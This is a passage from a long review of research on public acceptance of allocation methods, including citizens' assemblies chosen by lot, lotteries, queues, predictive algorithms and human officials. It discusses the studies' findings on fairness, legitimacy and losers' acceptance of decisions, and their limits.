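De Azevedo and Gölz argue that their rule leaves organisers no discretion except over the quotas, which they already have to justify. That is an improvement, but setting the quotas is the main value choice in the selection, because someone has to decide which differences between people matter for the question at hand. The ten panels that Flanigan and colleagues studied had quotas in four to eight categories. Each added quota rules out more possible panels and can make people's odds of selection more unequal, so organisers can't protect every group. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) also points out that quotas for women and for young people don't guarantee enough young women.

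Quotas for opinions would be the most contentious. An assembly on climate policy could match the population in age and schooling and still consist mostly of people who already want stricter rules. Germann therefore recommends that organisers always set quotas for views on the policy, though few do. Such quotas might reassure opponents, but organisers would have to choose the question used to measure those views, and its wording could change which side starts with a majority.

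Organisers also decide who is eligible. Luxembourg's 2022 climate assembly included foreign residents and people who commute from abroad, according to *When climate assemblies call for stringent climate mitigation policies* (Paulis, Pilet and colleagues, 2025). Neither group can vote in Luxembourg's national elections. American politicians are fighting over a similar question, whom to count in the census, which affects how many House seats each state gets.

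### Whether outsiders accept the result

Most people never sit on a citizens' assembly, so an assembly can settle a public dispute only if people outside it accept its decisions. *Public support for deliberative citizens' assemblies selected through sortition* (Pilet, Bol and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey that asked 14,043 people in 15 Western European countries whether it was a good idea to let randomly selected citizens make decisions instead of politicians. The average answer was 4.3 on a scale from 0 to 10, and 18 per cent answered zero. Support was higher among people who had less education or a low opinion of political elites.

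In an experiment within the survey, researchers told a random half of the respondents what share of their compatriots agreed with them about immigration, social benefits and European integration. Among these respondents, support for an assembly on an issue rose with the share of the country that agreed with them. They apparently worked out that a random sample would probably agree with the majority. Part of the support for sortition therefore comes from people expecting the result they want, and it may not last if they lose.

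Most assemblies only give advice, so asking people about replacing politicians is a demanding test. In *Scaling Up?*, Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022) tested how people respond to an advisory assembly when a decision goes against them. They asked 1,309 Irish citizens whether Ireland should introduce a basic income of €200 a week for every adult, then described an imaginary decision that always went against the respondent's view. A third read that no assembly had taken part, a third that an assembly had recommended the decision, and a third that an assembly had sided with them and been overruled. In each group, half read that parliament had made the final decision and half that voters had made it in a referendum.

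| Change in losers' ratings, on a scale from 0 to 10 | Fairness of the process | Willingness to accept the decision |
|---|---|---|
| An assembly recommended the decision | +0.96 | +0.58 |
| An assembly recommended the opposite | +0.45 | +0.14 (could be chance) |
| Referendum instead of a vote in parliament | +1.49 | +1.17 |

An assembly made losing easier to bear, mainly when the final decision followed its advice. The people who benefited were those with little trust in politicians. A referendum helped more than an assembly, perhaps because losers would rather vote themselves than be represented by someone like them.

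Overruling the assembly did no measurable harm in the Irish study, but it did in a Belgian one. Van Dijk and Lefevere (2022), in *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, described an assembly on transport to some of their 3,102 respondents and ordinary government decision-making to the others. Compared with ordinary decision-making, an assembly raised political support if the government adopted all its recommendations and lowered it if the government adopted none. The results may differ because respondents in the Belgian study also judged the decision-maker. A government that requests advice and then ignores it gives people a new reason to dislike it. The risk is considerable, since an OECD review of 55 cases found that only about four in ten assemblies had all their recommendations implemented.

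An assembly's membership also affects how people judge a decision that goes against them. In his later experiment, Germann gave 1,308 Irish residents a similar losing scenario and varied the make-up of the assembly. An assembly that closely mirrored the population raised ratings of fairness and acceptance by about 60 per cent of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers varied. The gain fell by about half when participants were told that people with the opposing view were over-represented by five percentage points, and it disappeared at 20 points. Having too many graduates also reduced the gain, as much among graduates as among everyone else.

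Biases of this size are common in real assemblies. The Irish assembly of 2016 to 2018 had too many middle-class and highly educated members, but Germann notes that the Irish media hardly discussed it. Some of the trust in assemblies may therefore depend on people not knowing who the members were.

Paulis and colleagues surveyed 1,777 people in Luxembourg in November 2022, after the 100 members of a real assembly there had proposed measures such as lower speed limits and higher taxes on fossil fuels. On average, respondents rated the acceptability of carrying out five of these proposals at 4.0 out of 10. Agreement with the proposals predicted acceptance very strongly, while people's opinion of the process wasn't significantly related to it overall. But among people who disagreed with the proposals, those who thought that assemblies work fairly were more accepting. These opinions weren't assigned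 at random, so the link may exist only because people who approve of assemblies are more accommodating.

In Northern Ireland, *Perception of the legitimacy of citizens' assemblies in deeply divided places* (2021) found that the public supported decision-making by an assembly even when they disagreed with the decision, but that people with strong ideological views were less supportive. In three American states, Már and Gastil's *Do voters trust deliberative minipublics?* found that respondents were on average unsure about such bodies or inclined to distrust them.

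### Ireland's referendum and France's filter

Ireland's constitution had banned abortion since 1983. Ariel Procaccia, a computer scientist who helped design Leximin, writes in Scientific American's *Citizens' Assemblies Are Upgrading Democracy* that public opinion had shifted by 2016, but even fairly progressive politicians avoided the subject for fear of losing votes. The assembly gave them a way to raise it. The assembly recommended legalising abortion, and in 2018 about two thirds of voters approved removing the ban.

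France's Citizens' Convention for Climate met in 2019 and 2020. President Macron had promised to pass on its proposals "without filter", but the government rejected 53 per cent of them and watered down or otherwise changed another 37 per cent, according to figures cited by Germann and colleagues. The dispute over climate policy continued, alongside a new one about whether the government had kept its word.

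The Irish experiment gives some support to the idea that a referendum makes the difference, but the two assemblies also had very different tasks. The Irish one had to answer a yes-or-no question on which opinion had already moved, while the French one produced a long programme with costs for many industries and households. A referendum doesn't guarantee success either. In 2005, nearly 58 per cent of voters in British Columbia backed the new electoral system proposed by the province's assembly, but it failed because the government had required 60. Irish governments have also ignored some assembly proposals, including one for fixed parliamentary terms.

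In Ireland, the assembly seems to have ended a deadlock among politicians, and the voters settled the constitutional question. Ending the deadlock was still a considerable achievement, because voters could settle the question only once it was put to them.

### Members nobody can remove

Procaccia compares an assembly to a legislature whose members have all agreed not to seek another term. The assembly's members owe nothing to a party or a donor, so they can say what they think and change their minds. They also resemble the population more than most parliaments do. De Azevedo and Gölz add that an unpredictable draw makes members harder to bribe, because nobody knows in advance whom to approach. These are strong reasons to prefer people chosen by lot when voters suspect politicians of protecting their careers or donors.

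The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that members of an assembly chosen by lot are not accountable to the rest of society, because no one elected them and no one can vote them out if they decide badly. Defenders reply that the members stand in for everyone else and decide as other people would after hearing the same evidence. Lafont answers that someone outside the assembly has no reason to believe this about herself. A committed opponent of abortion may be sure that no amount of discussion would have changed her mind, and an assembly with binding power would be asking her to defer blindly to strangers.

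Lafont objects to the same freedom from re-election that Procaccia values, so better selection algorithms can't resolve her concern. Keeping assemblies advisory addresses much of it, because elected politicians remain responsible for the decision. But it also lets them pick the recommendations they like, as France's government did. A referendum after the assembly lets everyone authorise or reject the proposal, but a country can hold only so many referendums, and few policies can be reduced to a ballot question as easily as Ireland's.

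## Experiments comparing algorithms, people, queues and lotteries

In their Brazilian housing survey, Bueno and colleagues compared need, a queue and a lottery, but not predictive scores or an official's judgement. Researchers who have included these got seemingly conflicting results. Johnson and Zhang (2025), in *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness*, found that most American parents thought a predictive algorithm fairer than each of four alternatives. *Resource Allocation by Algorithms: People Prefer Almost Any Alternative*, published in AI and Society in 2026, covered more than 1,400 people, five goods and five methods, and algorithms came near the bottom. Such experiments differ in the alternatives they offer and the questions they ask, which probably explains much of the conflict.

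### Who should get a tutor

Johnson and Zhang surveyed 4,378 parents from a nationally representative panel in November 2021. Each parent read about a school district whose pupils had fallen behind during the pandemic and which could not afford a tutor for everyone who needed one. The district was considering a computer model that predicted which pupils would have to repeat ninth grade. The researchers randomly varied the method that the model would replace, so each parent compared the model with only one alternative. Every method, including a weighted lottery, took account of family finances and school performance.

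| Method the model would replace | Parents who thought the model fairer |
|---|---|
| Weighted lottery | 81% |
| Fixed rule with an income cut-off | 61% |
| Parents' requests, or a school counsellor's judgement | 54–56% |

Parents preferred the model to human judgement, and preferred it by a larger margin to both the fixed rule and the lottery. The rule and the lottery are also algorithms, though simpler ones, so parents did not prefer mechanical methods in general.

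In explaining their answers, nearly all the parents who mentioned targeting wanted tutors to go to the pupils who needed them most, and they disliked the lottery because it might give a tutor to a child who was doing fine. They disagreed about how to identify the neediest pupils. Supporters of the model said that a counsellor's feelings about a child could not sway it, and that the neediest pupils often have nobody to ask on their behalf. Others thought a counsellor, unlike a computer, could see what was going on in a child's home. One parent argued that families who ask for help are more likely to use it.

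This disagreement was linked to education and politics. Among parents with a college degree, 70 per cent thought the model fairer than parents' requests, compared with 40 per cent of those with no more than a high-school education. The figures were 62 per cent for liberals and 32 per cent for conservatives. Parents also differed by education, but not by politics, on whether the model was fairer than counsellors. At least 80 per cent of every educational and political group thought the model fairer than the lottery.

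Johnson and Zhang had expected the opposite result for education, because earlier research found that schools respond more readily to well-off parents who press their case. The less educated parents tended to favour allocation by parents' requests, which probably works against their own children. Perhaps they didn't know this, or valued the right to ask even if others would ask more effectively. Either way, a survey of perceived legitimacy may overrate this method.

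The result also complicates Porter's theory that mechanical rules appeal where people distrust officials. The parents whom counsellors and schools had served worst, according to the earlier research, were not the most eager to replace human judgement.

### What changed when parents read about bias

The parents then read an update saying that, after a year, the district had noticed that the model never recommended tutors for pupils whose families moved often. The model had no records from their previous schools, so it rated them as low need. Many of these pupils came from lower-income families.

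Before the update, 63 per cent of parents called the model the fairer method. Afterwards, 43 per cent said the district should use it. Of those who had first thought it fairer, 37 per cent now advised against it. The share was about 44 per cent among those with no more than a high-school education and 34 per cent among those with a degree. Political views made no significant difference.

The fall from 63 to 43 per cent probably overstates the effect of the news. The two questions measured different things, since someone can think a method fairer and still not recommend it. Parents also read only about the model's faults. If they had learned that counsellors overlook new pupils too, some might still have favoured the model.

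The difference between the groups is harder to dismiss, since everyone read the same update. Parents who most resembled the families harmed by the model were more likely to turn against it. Johnson and Zhang suggest that biased algorithms may persist because the people with the most influence are the least exposed to the mistakes. If so, a lack of objections at a school board meeting would be poor evidence that the model had resolved the conflict.

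### Why draws do worse than queues

Lotteries are unpopular outside tutoring too. *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage* reports how fair people thought various ways of deciding which patients should get a ventilator were. A higher average means people thought the method fairer.

| Who gets the ventilator | Average fairness rating |
|---|---|
| Patients with the best chance of survival | 5.0 |
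| The youngest | 4.4 |
| The sickest | 4.2 |
| Those who would have the best quality of life afterwards | 3.8 |
| Those likely to benefit others in future | 3.7 |
| Those who have benefited others in the past | 3.3 |
| Those who arrived first | 3.3 |
| Patients chosen at random | 2.4 |

The queue did badly in this experiment, but the lottery did worse. Brazilians also preferred a queue to a lottery for housing. This preference needs explaining, because arriving first at a hospital is largely luck. People may think that waiting gives someone a claim, as some of the Americans whom Keswani and colleagues interviewed about kidney allocation did, and a lottery gives no credit for waiting.

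Medical ethicists, however, often rank lotteries above queues. *Lottery or Triage?* summarises their argument that a lottery is fairer than first come, first served or doctors' referrals, both of which are more likely to widen existing health gaps. A weighted lottery could narrow those gaps by giving deprived patients better odds.

The ethicists and the public may be considering different cases. The argument for lotteries is strongest when people have equal needs, but pupils differ in how much they need a tutor, and patients differ in how likely they are to survive. Saunders would agree with the public that an equal draw is unjust in such cases. By contrast, the school lotteries in San Francisco, New York and Chile mostly draw among children with equal priority.

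The tutoring and ventilator results don't show whether people accept a lottery more readily after reading that the remaining candidates are equally needy, but another experiment could test this. The effect may be small, since many parents in Chile rejected the official view that the remaining claims were equal.

### Choosing who divides the money

The parents in Johnson and Zhang's study stood to gain nothing from their answers, but *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2022) used real money in an online experiment with 362 people, recruited through a laboratory at the University of Hamburg. Participants earned tokens from a coin toss (representing luck), counting zeros in a grid (effort) and solving a puzzle from an intelligence test (talent).

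The researchers then paired the participants and showed them what each had earned. A decision-maker could leave the tokens alone, split them or give them to the other player. In some sessions, participants could say whether they wanted a person or an algorithm to decide. They made 1,152 such choices over six rounds and picked the algorithm 64 per cent of the time.

Participants knew little about what they were choosing. The instructions explained that the algorithm would apply patterns from a survey of several hundred people about fair distribution, but did not mention that it used the survey answers as probabilities. If one player had earned 100 tokens by effort and the other none, the algorithm left the tokens alone about 76 per cent of the time, split them about 22 per cent of the time, and in rare cases gave them all to the player who had earned nothing. It made a separate draw for each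 kind of token.

Suppose Mia has won tokens in the coin toss and Jonas has earned tokens by counting the zeros correctly. Some people would split all the tokens, some only Mia's, and some none. Hardly anyone would let Mia keep all her tokens and also give her half of Jonas's, but the algorithm could do this because it copied people's answers one task at a time.

Participants tolerated decisions based on principles they did not share, but objected to decisions that followed no principle, rating them about 1.4 points lower for fairness on a seven-point scale. Twelve per cent of the algorithm's decisions and 5 per cent of the human ones followed no principle. An institution that builds a formula from survey answers runs the same risk, because each weight may reflect what most people said even though none of them would defend the combination.

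People were also slightly more satisfied with human decisions, even after Chugunova and Luhan allowed for the inconsistent ones. The evidence on fairness is less clear. They found no significant difference in their main analysis, but when they compared the same people's ratings of both kinds of decision, the human ones scored about a quarter of a point higher. The gap is small, but most participants had asked for the algorithm, so support for a new system before it starts does not guarantee that people will like its decisions.

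### When people expect the official to be biased

Chugunova and Luhan thought that people might choose an algorithm to avoid a biased person. They had everyone pick a favourite between a painting by Klee and one by Kandinsky, because even a trivial shared taste can lead people to favour their own group. In some sessions, the players and the human decision-maker could all see which painting the others preferred. This information made no difference to how often participants chose the algorithm (63 per cent of the time without it and 64 per cent with it), but they rated decisions as less fair when favouritism was possible.

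Three online experiments published in 2022 showed the bias much more clearly. In the first, 119 people imagined applying for jobs at two companies, one where a personnel manager would decide and one where AI software would. They expected the software to be more impartial, but 77 per cent preferred the manager. They also thought they had a better chance of getting the job with the manager, and one explained that a machine would not take charm into account.

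In the second experiment, 369 people compared an impartial program with an official who openly preferred certain kinds of applicant. The decisions concerned jobs, lay-offs, university places and loans.

| What people knew about the human decision-maker | Chose the human | Chose the software |
|---|---|---|
| No bias mentioned (first experiment) | 77% | 23% |
| Biased in their favour | 63% | 37% |
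| Biased, but they didn't know which way | 37% | 63% |
| Biased against them | 19% | 81% |

The 318 participants in the third experiment received only a hint of bias. Among those who imagined that others in their profession looked down on them, 41 per cent chose an AI interviewer, compared with 19 per cent of those who imagined being highly respected. The paintings may have had no effect in Hamburg because participants there had even less reason to expect unfair treatment.

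Most people were happy to keep an official who was biased in their favor. Support for an impartial algorithm therefore partly reflects people's guesses about who would lose without it. A city that replaces officials' discretion with a formula can expect objections from the families who benefited from that discretion, and they may be the best placed to object.

### How the alternative changes the headline

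In the first two of these experiments, whether people preferred AI or a human depended on who the human was. Three quarters preferred a human to AI in the first, but four fifths preferred AI in the second, where the researchers had replaced an ordinary manager with one who was biased against the participants. People's view of computers need not have changed between the two.

The same could have happened with the tutors. Johnson and Zhang would have found overwhelming support for the model if they had compared it only with a lottery, but a narrow majority and a political divide if they had compared it only with parents' requests. Both results would have been correct, but a district that wants to replace its counsellors learns little from a comparison with a lottery it isn't considering.

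### Fairness, approval and preference

The results also depend on how the question is worded. The job applicants thought the software was more impartial but still did not want it to decide about them. If the researchers had asked only about impartiality, they would have reported a result in favor of AI.

People can also think a method is fair and still disapprove of it morally. In *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs*, Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) report that people expect algorithms to be more likely than humans to maximise some measured outcome, and object to this when the decision involves a moral trade-off. A parent might agree that a model applies the same standard to all pupils and still dislike having their child assessed only as a risk of repeating a year. Better data would not remove that objection. It is also not confined to computers, since patients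 at the Dallas meeting on kidneys objected to maximising years of life.

In *Who should decide how limited resources are prioritized?*, Rolison, Gooding and colleagues studied who should rank patients by need. They found that people describe computer programs and human staff in terms of four main qualities: agency, emotional experience, freedom from bias and freedom from error. People probably focus on bias when asked about fairness and give more weight to feeling and responsibility when asked who ought to decide, so surveys that ask these different questions could get opposite answers from the same people.

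### Picking one method or rating each alone

Johnson and Zhang made parents pick the fairer of two methods, and 81 per cent chose the alternative to a lottery. Parents had to choose even if they thought both methods reasonable or disliked both, so the result doesn't mean that only 19 per cent thought a lottery acceptable.

In Brazil, where each person judged a single method, 55 per cent said a lottery was just. The countries and the goods differ, so the form of the question can't explain the whole gap, but it must explain some of it. Johnson and Zhang also asked how sure parents were, on a scale where 1 meant that the old method was definitely fairer and 5 that the model was. Although majorities favoured the model, the average was only 3.57 against the lottery and between 3.07 and 3.17 against the other methods, close to the midpoint of 3.

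Experiments that ask people to choose between two methods help an institution decide which to adopt. Experiments in which people rate each method separately are a better guide to whether they will tolerate the one already in use, because rejected applicants don't usually have an alternative to compare it with.

### Deciding, and being decided about

Preferences may also depend on whether a person has to make the decision or live with it. In *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026), participants chose between giving $5 to provide one child with a mosquito net and giving $7 to provide seven children with vitamin A. The researchers paid out one donation in ten. Before choosing, some participants could hand the decision to another participant, and others could hand it to an AI.

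In two experiments with 5,639 participants, people delegated significantly more often when they could delegate to the AI. They also rated its moral abilities more highly when they had the option of using it, particularly if the donation was real. Hüholt and Szech conclude that people wanted to be rid of the responsibility and adjusted their beliefs to justify giving it up. They could adjust them because nobody had told them how good the AI was.

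Officials who allocate kidneys or flats face harder choices than this, and they may also be tempted to hand over responsibility for them. Rejected applicants have no such responsibility, so an agency's confidence in its new system, even if sincere, is a poor guide to how applicants will see it.

### Different things called an algorithm

The word "algorithm" covers very different systems in these experiments. Johnson and Zhang described a model trained to predict school failure. The Hamburg participants got a program that imitated public opinion with random draws, and the job applicants imagined software that judged their suitability. None of these is much like the House apportionment formula or deferred acceptance.

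People's preferences also depend on how the decision-maker is described. In another survey experiment, most people preferred a human decision-maker. A brief description of the data behind the algorithm reduced the share who did by 11 percentage points, while a description of the human's expertise raised it by only 3.

The best direct comparison is between Johnson and Zhang's model and their fixed rule. A majority of parents thought the model was fairer, although it was less transparent. Some preferred it because they thought it used more information over a longer period, while others disliked the weight that the rule gave to family income. This result is awkward for Danaher's demand for understandable procedures, but his argument concerns normative legitimacy, so a poll can't refute it. The parents had also read only a short description and had not received an unexplained refusal for their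 own child.

### From opinions to protests and lawsuits

None of these experiments followed people who had lost a real school place or flat. Johnson and Zhang acknowledge that they don't know whether parents who objected in the survey would also object at a school board meeting. RAND, an American research organisation, asked about lawsuits in a survey experiment on employment and unemployment decisions. But a survey can record only whether people think they would sue, and actually suing also takes money, a lawyer and a law that the decision may have broken.

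It is just as hard to predict from people's opinions of a rule whether they will leave, because two people who think it equally unfair may not have the same alternatives. Some parents can pay for private school, while a patient with no living donor can't walk away from the kidney waiting list.

A few experiments do measure behaviour. Chugunova and Luhan describe one by Bai and colleagues in an Alibaba warehouse, where either a computer terminal or a human manager gave workers lists of items to collect. Those who got their lists from the computer thought them fairer and worked almost 20 per cent more efficiently. But the lists only assigned tasks, so no worker stood to lose a place or a home.

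*We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm* (Dolan, 2026) reports that, in experiments with more than 6,000 participants, people gave up money to punish unfair machines as often as they did to punish unfair humans. This is discouraging for institutions that hope a computer will absorb the public's anger. But the experiments may not predict sustained conflict, because punishing an algorithm took a single decision, while the New Yorkers who challenged the housing preference had to keep their lawsuit going for years.

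## Experiments on when losers accept the result

Most of those experiments asked people which method they preferred or thought fairer. To end a dispute, an institution needs the losers to accept the result, and winners' approval is a poor predictor of whether losers will. In Rio de Janeiro, for example, winning a housing lottery made people more likely to call the lottery just.

Researchers on procedural justice, the study of when people see a decision process as fair, have long argued that a fair procedure makes losing easier to accept. MacCoun (2005) reviewed three decades of this work and concluded that people care deeply about how decisions are made, even when the outcome goes against them.

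### What Chicagoans said about police and courts

Some of the best-known evidence comes from *What Is Procedural Justice?* (1988), for which the psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed 652 Chicago residents about a recent experience with the police or the courts. They reported how good the outcome was, how it compared with their expectations, and how fair the outcome and the procedure were.

Fairness mattered far more than a favourable result. On average, judgements of fairness explained 24 per cent of the variation in people's satisfaction and their views of the authorities, beyond what favourable treatment and results explained. Favourable treatment and results added only about 1 per cent to what fairness explained.

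This is weaker support for the claim about procedures than it seems. Tyler's measure of fairness included whether people thought the result itself was fair, so the 24 per cent cannot be attributed to the procedure alone. People unhappy with a result may also have decided afterwards that the procedure was unfair.

Tyler also asked what made a procedure seem fair, and found that seven things contributed independently:

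- the authorities' effort to be fair
- their honesty
- their politeness and concern for people's rights
- people's chance to present their case and influence the decision
- the quality of the decision
- ways to correct errors
- the absence of bias

An algorithm can be rated as unbiased, but it's odd to credit a formula with effort or politeness. The list omits consistency, the criterion algorithms meet most reliably, although several earlier studies had found it to be the most important.

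Tyler built on work by John Thibaut and Laurens Walker, who distinguished control over the decision from control over what the decider hears. Later studies found that people care at least as much about being heard as about controlling the decision. This is a problem for most allocation algorithms, which give applicants little chance to be heard. For example, a family can rank schools on a form but can't explain why it needs its first choice.

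### The same procedure looks worse to losers

Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *AI Resource Allocation*, decided at random who won, to measure how the result changed people's view of the procedure. They asked 929 adults in Germany to try out an AI system that supposedly allocated tasks at work, working-time arrangements, allotment gardens and kindergarten places. Participants entered their preferences and waited while 40 fictitious people seemed to do the same. Participants got what they wanted in two of the four cases and something else in the other two.

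| Rating | Scale | How much lower after losing |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness of the result | 1 to 5 | 1.44 |
| Fairness of the procedure | 1 to 5 | 0.83 |
| Acceptance of the decision | 1 to 5 | 0.69 |
| Trust in the system | 1 to 5 | 0.65 |
| Willingness to use it in future | 1 to 7 | 0.86 |

Winners and losers went through the same procedure, but losing made it seem much less fair. Some of the link Tyler found between fairness and satisfaction may therefore arise because the result affects how fair people think the procedure was.

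The researchers also varied the explanation. A third of participants got none, a third read a short list of the factors the system considered, and a third got a technical account with a diagram of a neural network and a table of what other people wanted. The explanations made no difference to ratings on average, and they helped losers no more than winners. Participants gave higher ratings when they saw the task as mechanical rather than human, but only by about a tenth of a point for a typical difference in how people saw the task.

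Participants knew they would not really lose a garden or a kindergarten place, so the effect of losing could be larger in real life. They also read the explanation before they learned the result, and it described only how the system worked, so the losers never learned why they had lost.

### When the wrong group comes first

People may also reject a decision because it serves a value they disagree with, even if they lost nothing themselves. In *Governing amid Diversity*, Tyler tested whether fair procedures make government legitimate among people who differ in background and ideology. He contrasted this view with theories that legitimacy depends on the public agreeing with the government's decisions.

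A German study of Covid vaccine allocation gives those theories some support. Lünich and Kieslich (2022), in *Exploring the roles of trust and social group preference on the legitimacy*, surveyed 1,602 people in spring 2021, when most Germans could not yet get a vaccine. Respondents read that either teachers or prisoners would be vaccinated first, and that either a computer system or the country's standing commission on vaccination had made the decision. They then said how far they accepted the decision, agreed with it, were satisfied with it and recognised it.

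Teachers and prisoners both faced a high risk of infection, but respondents much preferred to vaccinate teachers early. They had rated early vaccination 4.31 out of 5 for teachers and 2.09 for prisoners. Putting prisoners first lowered the decision's legitimacy rating by 0.66 points, from about 3.3 to 2.7. This drop is much smaller than the gap in preference, so some people may have accepted a priority they disliked.

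Neither the type of decider nor trust in it changed the effect of the group's identity. People who trusted the commission or the computer reacted to prisoners getting priority much as others did. Lünich and Kieslich gave no reason for putting either group first, so they could not test whether an argument about infection in prisons would have reduced the opposition.

Their paper also describes a real dispute over vaccine priority in Bavaria, where in early 2021 an algorithm gave appointments to the oldest people first. To fit in younger people at high risk, such as medical staff, it assigned each of them a random age between 80 and 100. This put about 95 per cent of them ahead of people who were actually 80. Few 80-year-olds got appointments, and after complaints officials had to contact them individually. People objected to whom the algorithm favoured, and a trusted operator would not have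 made that ranking more sensible.

### Telling people why they lost

Reasons seem to help more when they concern the individual case. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) showed 4,250 people in Germany three official letters rejecting an asylum seeker's request to move nearer his sister, a child's application for a bilingual daycare place, and an application for a master's degree in psychology. Some participants saw letters signed by an official, while others saw letters stating that the decision was fully automated. The researchers also varied the reason given and asked how fair the result and the treatment of the applicant were.

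| What the letter added | In the daycare case | Gain in fairness, human decision | Gain in fairness, automated decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reference to the regulations | The office followed the applicable regulations | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| The general rule | Places depend on capacity, with the aim of care close to home | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| What would have changed the result | The mother could have got an offer by considering centres further away | 0.74 | 1.10 |
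| The cause of the refusal | The centres she chose had no places left | 0.82 | 1.22 |

The gains are over a letter that gave no reason, in points on a seven-point scale. Letters that gave an individual reason also stated the general rule.

Participants rated human decisions as fairer than automated ones with every type of letter, but individual reasons reduced the gap from about half a point or more to about 0.2. The gap practically disappeared in the university case but remained at about 0.3 in the daycare case. Perhaps people assume that an official has looked at the file, so a specific reason reassures them more when it comes from a machine.

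In the daycare case, participants thought it fairer to explain what caused the result than to say what would have changed it. The mother wanted a place within walking distance, so telling her that she could have applied further away may have sounded like blame.

The smallest gains are troubling because even a reference to the regulations made the decision seem fairer, though it gave applicants no information, since officials have to follow the regulations anyway. When an official had rejected the university applicant, the reference worked even better than the general rule. An institution could therefore seem more legitimate without giving losers anything they could check or challenge.

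These results are hard to reconcile with those of Esch and colleagues, whose explanations had no effect. Those explanations described the system in general, and general explanations were also less effective in the letters. But this can't fully explain the difference, because even a general rule made the letters seem fairer. Henning and Langenbach's participants judged a stranger's refusal, whereas Esch and colleagues' participants imagined their own. People may find it easier to appreciate a good reason for a refusal when it affects someone else.

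Danaher pointed out that even the programmers of a complex predictive model may be unable to say what caused a result, so it is useful that participants rated both kinds of individual reason about equally overall. But Henning and Langenbach wrote the reasons themselves and did not test whether a real model could produce accurate ones.

### A person in the process, and a chance to object

*Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2022) reports an earlier experiment that varied how much a human official took part in decisions. The researchers recruited 1,598 people in the United States through an online marketplace for paid tasks. Each read about decisions on where police should search people for weapons, which pupils a school should admit and where to settle refugees.

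| Who decides | Average fairness, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| An official who always makes their own assessment as well as using the computer's | 5.20 |
| An official without a computer | 4.89 |
| An official who usually relies on the computer and sometimes checks | 4.84 |
| The computer, with no human override | 4.64 |

People thought that a computer and an attentive official would be more accurate together, which partly explains why they rated that combination highest. They gave similar ratings to an unaided official and one who usually follows the computer, which is less reassuring because it suggests that an institution could hand most of its decisions to a computer and keep much of the approval by leaving someone nominally in charge.

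The participants rated these procedures without learning any results. Their answers are therefore useful to an institution choosing a system, but they can't show whether a human official makes losing easier to accept.

There is less evidence about hearings and appeals. Henning and Langenbach cite experiments by Chen and colleagues (2022) in which a right to a hearing made automated legal decisions seem fairer. In Tyler's survey, ways to correct errors contributed to perceived fairness, but only a third of respondents knew of an agency they could have complained to. An appeal also has to be able to change something, and after an honest draw, as in France, there is usually no error to correct.

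### Models that vote on each delivery

People can also have a say earlier, by helping to write the rule, as patients did with the American kidney formula. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) tested a way to do this at 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh. Shops and other donors offer it surplus food, staff choose an organisation such as a food pantry to receive each donation, and volunteers deliver it. On busy days, each staff member on duty had to place more than 100 donations. They often chose what was convenient, and 20 per cent of the organisations received 70 per cent of the donations.

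The charity wanted to share the food more fairly, but it had to weigh fairness against volunteers' time. Donors were often in wealthier areas, so sending food to the nearest organisation saved time but could neglect poorer neighbourhoods.

Over a year, the researchers worked with donors, recipient organisations, volunteers and staff to build a model of each person's views. Participants compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in features such as distance, local poverty and the time since their last donation. A computer estimated from their answers how much weight they gave each feature. Participants could also set the weights themselves, and then chose the model that represented them better. According to *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), many participants made up to 100 comparisons, and their models predicted such choices with about 90 per cent accuracy.

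When a donation arrives, every model ranks all possible recipients. The system combines the rankings using the Borda rule, which gives m − k points to the option ranked in position k out of m. Suppose three models rank three pantries: one near the donor, one in a poor area, and one that has gone a long time without a donation.

| | Near | Poor area | Long wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer's model | 2 | 0 | 1 |
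| Recipient's model | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Donor's model | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The pantry with the long wait comes first, although two of the three models ranked another pantry higher. The Borda rule often favours an option that most voters find tolerable. The system then shows staff the scores and how each group ranked the options, and staff make the final decision.

When the researchers ran the algorithm on past donations, it distributed food more equitably than the staff had without making deliveries less efficient. Participants said they trusted the algorithm and thought it fair, and they became more sympathetic to the charity's difficulties. Building the models also exposed inconsistencies in how managers made decisions.

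The evidence on distribution is stronger than the evidence on trust, because the test on past donations compared the algorithm directly with the staff's choices. For trust, there was no comparison group that used the same algorithm without helping to build it. The participants were also volunteers, and only 15 of the original 23 completed every individual session, including two of the six donors. The people who ate the food did not take part, and staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them.

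The setting was also unusually friendly. Everyone wanted to reduce waste and feed people. A pantry that missed one delivery could receive another soon, whereas a patient who misses a kidney may not get another chance. The voting step would work just as well among people with opposing interests, but the losers might find it less persuasive.

### Larger groups and newer trials

*Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a more recent method for deciding which community projects to fund. A committee of citizens sets some of the method's parameters before the algorithm runs. The algorithm then spends virtual budgets on projects, with one budget for each participant and one for each value the committee wants to promote. Afterwards each participant gets a receipt showing how their budget was spent. Someone whose favourite project lost can see what her budget paid for instead, which is similar to the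 individual reasons that worked in Henning and Langenbach's letters.

Involving a whole country is harder. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that people tire of repeated consultations that produce no tangible result. Models that vote on people's behalf could reduce this burden, because people would state their views only occasionally. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests a similar vote for AI systems assembled from many contributors' models, but its authors ran their own system centrally and did not test such a vote.

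### How much a good procedure can make up for

Reasons and participation can soften a loss. The individual reasons in the refusal letters raised fairness ratings by 12 to 20 per cent of the scale's length, while losing lowered ratings of Esch and colleagues' procedure by about 21 per cent. But the letters were about strangers, so the comparison doesn't show that a good reason would cancel most of the effect of losing. To test that, researchers would have to study people with something at stake and vary both the result and the reason they are given.

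The Irish experiment on citizens' assemblies provides better evidence on losers. It found that a referendum made people more willing to accept a decision they opposed. That finding may not apply to the charity's algorithm, because a referendum gives every voter a say and only 23 people helped to build the algorithm.

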